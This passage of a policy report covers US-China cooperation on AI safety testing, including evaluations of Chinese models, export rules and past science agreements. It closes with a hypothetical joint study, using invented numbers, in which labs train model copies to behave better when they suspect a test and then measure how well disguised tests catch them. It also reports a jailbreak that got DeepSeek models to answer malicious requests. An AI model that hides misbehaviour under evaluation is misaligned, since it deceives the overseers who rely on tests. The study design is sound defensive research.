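- **The Shanghai AI Laboratory** has the most relevant technical experience. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and then tested models for hacking, biological risks and deception. It also builds its own models, so an American agency that shared a test with it would be sharing it with a developer.
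- **The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology**, a research institute under the industry ministry, has persuaded 17 Chinese companies to sign voluntary safety commitments. It would suit work on company procedures.
- **The national cybersecurity standards committee**, known as TC260, published an AI safety framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. It would be the obvious partner for an incident format, since it can turn a text into a Chinese standard.

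American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together in a committee of the International Organization for Standardization, whose secretariat is American. Its work is slow and mostly covers general subjects, but it needs no new agreement.

As far as public records show, China does not belong to the main international network of AI testing bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. Its members have tested models together, and NIST lists testing practices that the network has published. Chinese laboratories can read these practices but had no part in writing them. China has promoted its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

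### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI doesn't need the Chinese government's permission to test most Chinese models, because the developers let anyone download them. It first evaluated three DeepSeek models, and NIST published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI has published several more assessments in 2026, including *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, on a model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI.

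| Model | Date of results | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind American models on almost every test; with a common trick, the most secure of the three answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out; as good overall as an American model from six months earlier |
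| Kimi K3, tested with Britain | July 2026 | Far behind the best American models at hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76%. K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in 41 attempts, while the American models did so in about 20 of 41. These results were preliminary, and the two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests on K3 because of how it was hosted.

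The gap may not last. Britain's AI Security Institute found that downloadable models trailed the leading models in hacking by six to ten months in its 2025 tests and by less in more recent ones. If the lag keeps shrinking, dangerous skills that appear first in closed American models will soon be available to anyone a few months later. That prospect gives both governments a reason to compare safeguards.

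American officials make this harder by how they present the tests. Commerce Secretary Lutnick introduced the first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The numbers may be sound, but a Chinese scientist who cited them would be repeating an argument for buying American AI.

Chinese officials do not seem to have responded to the tests themselves, but they have responded to a separate charge that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation. On July 22, 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of secretly copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied the next day that China opposed turning technology and trade into political issues, Phoenix Television reported. When several American agencies named six Chinese companies in September, another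 spokesperson, Mao Ning, rejected "unfounded accusations" and called for more cooperation on AI, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry responded more harshly, calling distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

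Some Chinese commentators see the testing itself as part of a campaign against China. In September the business site Huxiu published a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that urged the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The translation's introduction said that talk of security threats served to justify suppressing China. Testers would also have to rely on quick standard tests to meet the 72-hour deadline. The Kimi K3 results came a week after that model's release, and the GLM-5.2 assessment took 22 days.

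Members of Congress are pressing for more testing and less contact with China. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is a good argument for research on better evaluations, but the committee recommends building American alternatives, tracking where Chinese models are used and working with allies.

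American testers can download Chinese models, but Chinese testers cannot download the leading American ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. So joint testing would give American officials little new access and Chinese officials a lot. Comparing methods is a more equal exchange, which may be why Bessent proposed it.

### What the unofficial dialogues produced

Scientists from both countries have met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The conveners include two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on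 verification.

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting as a sign that cooperation on verification is emerging. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bengio is one of the paper's authors and two others work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. The meetings show that senior Chinese scientists will sign a detailed public statement on AI risks, but have not led to a joint test or a shared tool.

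The United States and China were among 30 countries that supported a scientific report on AI safety organised by Britain in May 2024. The report reviewed existing research, so nobody had to reveal anything new. The Singapore exchange does something similar for research priorities, and scholars from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended the first exchange in 2025.

These meetings are useful for finding out which subjects the other side will discuss. They can't give anyone access to a model or a secret test, or protect a scientist who shares too much.

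### Export rules on both sides

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning the export of 40 more technologies or requiring licences for it. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned, including the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

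The draft's effect on joint testing depends mainly on how a foreigner uses the model. The draft covers setting up a restricted model abroad but not access over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

Suppose CAISI and a Chinese company agreed to test an unreleased Chinese model that used a restricted technology. The company would need a licence to send the model's files for CAISI to run in the United States. It would not need one if CAISI sent its questions to the company's computers, but the company could then read every question. The partners would therefore have a reason to choose the arrangement that exposes the test. A secure enclave in a third country would keep the questions secret, but setting up the model there would probably count as export.

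American law has a similar exemption for published technology, but it also treats showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen inside the United States as an export to China. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone writes it down, so an ordinary science agreement could not cover the Energy Department's tests of AI models for nuclear risks. The Pentagon's list of foreign institutions also deters American universities from joint research.

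In both countries, the law is least restrictive toward material that is already public. Test questions lose their value once they are public, so joint work on the more sensitive evaluations would need explicit approval from both governments.

The Chinese ministries took comments on the draft until November 15 and do not appear to have published a final list. Exporters can't wait for one, however, because the duty to register exports would apply immediately, even to those under way, according to Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a Berlin consultancy, in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

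## Which of the agreement's mechanisms could carry AI work

Officials who want to set up joint AI research could borrow arrangements that other fields have tried. The table compares eight of them. Some came under the 1979 agreement, while others ran alongside it or, like the exchange between the weapons laboratories, without any agreement between the governments.

| Case | What the two sides shared | Who paid | Who could check | What ended or limited it |
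|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folic acid study | A study plan and records of about 248,000 women | Both sides' health agencies | Both, from the same records | It finished |
| Flu network | Viruses, gene sequences, training | Mostly China; the US for training | Other laboratories could test what arrived, but not see what China held back | Late samples from 2017; weaker links since |
| Wuhan grant | Results of virus experiments | The US, through a nonprofit | Nobody, once the institute stopped replying | The US cut the money in 2020 |
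| Daya Bay | All the detector data | Both governments and others | Both, with separate analyses | It finished |
| Reactor regulators | Rules, advice, inspections | Each agency, its own costs | Inspectors from both agencies | Trade secrets and some computer codes |
| Weapons laboratories | Methods for guarding nuclear material | Each side, its own costs | Both, in a demonstration room only | The Cox Committee's accusations in 1999 |
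| Chang'e-4 landing | The landing time and place; orbiter data | Each agency, its own costs | Both | Congress's ban on NASA, which made repeats difficult |
| Clean energy centre | Test results and a few inventions | Each government for its own researchers, plus companies | The partners in each project | Companies kept their existing technology to themselves |

The folic acid study and the Daya Bay experiment answered their research questions, and the flu laboratories and reactor regulators kept exchanging material for decades. In all four cases, each side did much of the work itself and had its own reasons to continue, and the ordinary exchanges did not require anyone to admit a failure.

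Outside checking mattered less than the partners' incentives. The American physicists could not audit the reactors at Daya Bay, and the Chinese nuclear regulator relied on American analysis that it had not repeated. In both cases, neither side had much to gain by misleading the other. The institute in Wuhan had a great deal to lose by opening its notebooks, and its contract did not change that.

The weapons laboratories are the exception, because their exchange had much the same advantages and politics still ended it. The clean energy centre had the best ownership rules but produced few joint inventions.

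Eight cases are also too few to separate the effect of good design from the effect of an uncontroversial subject. Neutrino research, for example, drew no anger in Congress. AI is much more contested, so the mechanisms below matter mainly for how much they reduce what either government could lose.

### Protocols between agencies

Most practical cooperation under the agreement happened through protocols, because they let two agencies interested in a subject settle terms while the main text stayed vague. The 1979 metrology protocol would be an obvious model for a protocol on AI evaluation.

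It is harder to say who would sign. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Those who know how to test models often lack political authority, and those with authority lack the capacity to test. The report names nine American bodies or groups of bodies with something to contribute, from CAISI to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or risk talks with China. A June 2026 executive order has also begun to set up a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities, and CAISI could not pass classified results to a Chinese laboratory under an ordinary science protocol.

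Private ownership changes more. The CDC could decide for itself to send a virus to Beijing, but CAISI needs a company's consent to share anything about an unreleased model. Companies can also lose control of access at short notice. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and withdrew it after the US government restricted foreign access on June 12. The government later lifted the controls on the model, but a joint study that depended on it would have lost access in the meantime.

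A protocol should therefore cover methods and leave particular models to short annexes, which companies could choose to join. In their CSIS essay, Seligsohn and Kennedy suggest that universities and laboratories outside the agreement declare that they will follow its principles. AI companies could do the same for an annex, although a declaration would not bind them.

Two testing bodies can work together under a simple agreement. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes signed a memorandum to develop tests together and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Washington and Beijing trust each other far less than these allies did, but using a public model would suit them even better, because neither would have to ask the other for access.

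### The Joint Commission

The Joint Commission could approve a list of AI projects, but it has met too rarely to supervise them. In some years only its secretariat met, according to the Congressional Research Service. The commission's American co-chair, Michael Kratsios, is also wary of the AI Dialogue.

The particle physicists' committee is a better pattern. It met every year, its members understood the work, and the laboratories handled the details. An AI version would need to meet about once a month, perhaps by video, with the same few people on each side.

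Who attends the meetings matters as much as how often they are held. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the poor result in Geneva in 2024 partly to the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. They want both countries to pair senior officials with people who can test models. They report rumours that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the new talks. Sending him would show that Beijing took the talks seriously, but it would not help two laboratories agree on how to count a failed test.

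### Separate budgets

The clean energy centre's rule that each government pay its own researchers is the easiest mechanism to reuse. Congress has less to object to when no federal money goes to China, and neither government can stop the other's half of a project by cutting its own funding.

American chip controls would put the Chinese half of a large study at a disadvantage. The partners should choose models small enough to run on ordinary research computers and agree on a minimum number of test runs, so that a poorer laboratory doesn't run too few tests and report a less reliable result.

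Separate budgets also remove a source of pressure, because a partner that funds no work abroad cannot demand records in return. An AI study would need another way to get both sides to finish, and the simplest is to make each half useful on its own.

### Ownership plans

AI partners could follow the clean energy teams in settling ownership before they start work, but they would need different terms.

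AI evaluation produces few patents. Its valuable products are test questions, techniques for getting the most out of a model, and the model's files, which their owners protect mostly by secrecy. A plan written for batteries would cover who may license an invention but not whether a laboratory may train its next model on the other side's test, which matters more. A ban on such training would be worth writing down, but neither side could enforce it. Partners should assume that the other side will train on whatever they share, and share only what they could accept losing in this way.

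The plan also ought to say who may publish, and when, because the agreement's default is to share results openly.

### Blinded studies

Blinding kept the Daya Bay analysts from biasing their result. It is the most promising of these mechanisms for AI research, where a tester makes many small choices about wording, scoring and the number of attempts. It is also inexpensive, needs no treaty and reveals no secrets.

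Daya Bay's other advantage, that both sides analysed the same events from the same detectors, is harder to reproduce. An American and a Chinese laboratory that each test their own model are studying different things. They can keep a model from changing during the study by using a downloadable version and recording a fingerprint of its files. They can't stop the model from guessing that it is in a test, a problem that did not arise with neutrinos. The worked study at the end of this section deals with both problems.

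### Staff in the other country

Some of the most useful exchanges depended on people training or working in the other country. Staff of the Beijing flu centre trained in Atlanta, and American reactor inspectors worked at Sanmen. Staff posts are also easy to lose, as happened when the CDC's Beijing office shrank.

Even a short visit to an AI laboratory might expose unreleased models, security arrangements and unpublished techniques, and American export rules could apply to the visit. The Chinese side has similar worries, and American researchers might fear an exit ban. The US-UK memorandum envisaged exchanges of personnel, but it is an agreement between allies and a poor guide to what the United States and China would accept.

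A smaller step would be to put a technical officer in each embassy, without access to laboratories, and leave joint laboratory work for later. The officer would know whom to call and could explain an ambiguous message on the incident channel at any hour.

### Certified exceptions

The "no risk" test for exceptions to NASA's ban makes sense if the aim is to prevent nearly all cooperation. The ban does not cover CAISI, so Congress would have to extend the mechanism for it to apply to AI testing.

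Some form of certification might still be worth having, because it would let nervous members of Congress see what the agencies were doing. The agency could certify a category of work for a year instead of certifying each meeting, and it could weigh the risks against the benefits. It could use the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues consider as a checklist. For example, it could certify that comparing test methods on downloadable models poses little risk on any of the four counts. Secret tests of biological skills would rightly fail.

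### Fixed terms

The five-year term forced both governments to revisit the agreement, which is how it gained an annex on inventions and stronger wording on researchers' safety. Since 2016, the term has also given opponents of the agreement a regular opportunity to block its renewal.

Five years is too long to commit to a fixed list of AI projects, but the two countries would probably need longer than that to get used to working together. A protocol could run for five years, with annexes of six to twelve months for individual studies. AI partners should also copy the particle physics accord's rule that projects already under way continue after one side withdraws.

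### Three legal routes

**Amending the 1979 agreement.** Nobody appears to have publicly proposed amending the renewed agreement to include AI safety testing, or campaigned against the idea. The closest anyone came to support was before the renewal, when the Quincy Institute wanted the agreement to reflect American priorities in AI and biotechnology. The State Department took the opposite approach. In China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), Cohen judges that the agreement has probably helped China more than the United States, but thinks Americans now have something to gain from engagement. That supports using the agreement more, but not specifically adding AI to it.

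DeMarco gives a reason for caution, which is that a narrower agreement may do more for the relationship if it avoids sensitive topics. Adding AI would expose the earthquake and flu work to opposition from the members of Congress who tried to stop the last renewal. Judging by that renewal, the talks would also be slow. An exchange of letters stating that safety testing is not "development" of a critical technology would be quicker, though opponents would notice that too.

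**A separate AI protocol.** After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models from non-state actors, MacCarthy and Schonander report. He counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important results, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The published September texts include a dialogue and a channel but no protocol, so by "protocol" he may have meant the talks themselves.

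Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society thinks Beijing has good reason to back a best-practices protocol. Lee told DigiChina that Chinese officials first treated Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds software vulnerabilities, as hype or a pretext for restricting access. They then began to worry that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed.

Public opposition is mostly to something larger than a technical accord between two testing bodies. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported the two leaders' positions on the day they met in Shenzhen. A technical accord would not regulate anyone, but its sponsors would have to keep saying so. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage, according to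 China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He cited the lack of data and the two sides' different views of the risks, and thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. A modest protocol would be close to what he describes.

**Building on the AI Dialogue.** This route has by far the most support, though its supporters want different things from it. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly without bargaining. The experts would discuss hacking, weapons and reliability failures, and how each country tests for them, but not export controls or Chinese access to American models. They borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment the idea of "parallel" action, in which each country improves its own testing whether or not the other does.

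Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, would seek more ambitious agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both too ambitious for the next phase, and they are probably right. Both governments promised another session for November 2026, but neither appears to have announced that it took place. However, MacCarthy and Schonander do not address a weakness of a parallel exchange. If neither side owes the other anything, either can attend and listen without contributing.

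Several Chinese scholars conditionally support technical exchanges. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes exchanges on safety evaluation, shared terminology, and joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, according to AI Safety China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that when officials use the same words to describe a real danger and to justify shutting out a competitor, it is hard to tell which they mean. CAISI publishes its tests of Chinese models under a mandate to assess "adversary" systems, which gives Dong's concern some support.

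The Dialogue has political approval but lacks published rules on data, ownership and who does the work. At the event China Daily reported on, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that a "green light from the top" matters a great deal on the Chinese side. Singer (2026), also of Carnegie, argued before the May summit that there will never be a good time for such diplomacy but that 2026 was much better than 2024.

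The most practical first step is for the Dialogue to approve a short, non-binding memorandum between two testing bodies, like the one the reactor regulators signed in 2007. The memorandum should have its own term, so that it survives if the trade talks fail. If a few studies go well, the agencies can turn the memorandum into a proper protocol, and the governments can decide in the next renewal talks whether that protocol belongs under the 1979 agreement.

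Universities could also work together without any of these mechanisms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint research on AI governance has grown even though official policy cooperation has not. It cites a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University where Chinese scholars and researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum compared the two countries' rules. The Pentagon has since added Fudan to its list, which makes such meetings riskier for American universities.

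### A joint study of models that suspect a test

At the Brookings event in October 2026, Sheehan suggested that the two countries exchange ideas on testing AI systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. Nobody seems to have published a plan for a joint study. In one possible design, described below with invented numbers, each country uses its own models and shares only methods and scores.

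Nobody knows which models behave differently under test, and a laboratory can't measure how well a detector finds this behaviour without some cases where it knows the answer. So researchers have to make those cases by training copies of a model to hide bad behaviour. Recipes for this have been published.

Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory take part in the study. Each picks a downloadable model from its own country and gives it the harmless office job of sorting files, with the single rule that it must never open the folder marked "private".

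1. The two laboratories agree on terms and scoring, and decide what counts as breaking the rule. They would not start from zero, because an unofficial dialogue involving Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has already produced three reports on AI terminology, according to CISS.
2. In each laboratory, one team trains 40 copies of the model. Twenty are "steady" and slip up equally often whether or not they suspect a test. The other 20 are "wary" and behave better when they do. The team writes down which are which and sends the other country a fingerprint of that answer key, so that it cannot change the key later.
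3. A second team, which has not seen the key, gives every copy 200 tasks that are plainly tests and 200 disguised as ordinary work. It flags any copy that breaks the rule at least ten more times in the disguised tasks.
4. The second team freezes its list of flagged copies. Only then does the first team open the key and count how many wary copies the testers caught.
5. The laboratories swap instructions for disguising tasks. Each trains 40 new copies and repeats the test on its own model with the other's method.

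Both could run the tasks on Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Bucknall and colleagues say that general frameworks like this probably don't expose national secrets, and testing institutes from several countries have already used Inspect together.

#### What the scores would show

If a steady copy breaks the rule 5% of the time in both kinds of task, it will average ten breaks in each set of 200, and chance alone will produce a gap of ten or more only about 1.5% of the time. A wary copy breaks the rule in 2% of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 12% of the tasks it believes are real. Whether the testers catch it depends on how often it recognises the disguised tests.

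| Disguised tasks the wary copy recognises as tests | Average breaks in 200 open tests | Average breaks in 200 disguised tasks | Chance of catching the copy | Chance with 800 tasks of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 24 | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 60% | 4 | 12 | About 35% | About 95% |
| All | 4 | 4 | Almost none | Almost none |

In the middle row, the copy breaks the rule in 6% of the disguised tasks because the disguise works in 40% of them (0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 2%). In the last column, the testers flag a gap of 20 instead of 10, which keeps false alarms at about 1%. More runs make up for a mediocre disguise but not for one that never works, because then the two sets of answers look the same however many the testers collect. Testers who see no gap therefore cannot tell a model that behaves consistently from one that recognises every disguised task.

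The swap in the fifth step makes a joint study better than two separate ones. Suppose the laboratories catch these numbers of wary copies out of 20.

| | American disguises | Chinese disguises |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 13 | 18 |
| Chinese model | 7 | 16 |

If each laboratory had tested only its own model with its own disguises, the Americans would have caught 13 wary copies and the Chinese 16, and the two laboratories would have looked about equally good. But across the full table, the Chinese disguises caught 34 of 40 wary copies and the American ones 20 of 40, a gap too large to put down to luck. The Chinese model also seems harder to fool, with 23 of its copies caught against 31 of the American model's, but luck could plausibly explain that difference, and the laboratories would need to test more copies to be sure.

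#### What could go wrong

Either laboratory could invent its scores. Blinding keeps honest researchers from fooling themselves, and the fingerprint stops a laboratory from rewriting the key, but neither proves that anyone ran the tests. Because both models are downloadable and the laboratories have exchanged their training recipes, each could rebuild a few of the other's copies and see whether it gets similar results. The results would not match exactly, since training involves some randomness.

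Each side also has less reason to lie than it would about a product. The researchers spoiled the copies on purpose, so a low score reflects badly on the disguise rather than on a company. A newspaper could still report that a Chinese or American model "hides from its testers", so the two sides should agree beforehand how to describe the results.

The testing methods are the main thing that could leak to a developer. Anyone who knows how testers disguise a task can train a model to recognise the disguise. Each laboratory should therefore share only the disguises it could do without, and keep others for testing real products. As a result, the study may compare each side's second-best methods.

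A good score would also be weaker evidence than it seems. The testers' colleagues designed the wary copies, so the testers know roughly how those copies misbehave. A model that picked up the habit by accident in ordinary training might show it differently. A method that misses the wary copies will probably miss real cases too, but one that catches them all may still fail on a real model.

The paperwork would be light compared with most of the alternatives. No unreleased models, personal data or money would cross the border. If the laboratories published the recipes and scoring rules at the start, they could probably rely on the exemptions for public material in both countries' export rules. Each side would keep the disguised tasks in its own country and own its software.

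The study would take about six months, with two to agree on the terms and about four for training, testing and the swap. The companies would probably have released newer models by then. The ranking of the disguises might still hold for those models, but the laboratories would have to run the study again to find out.
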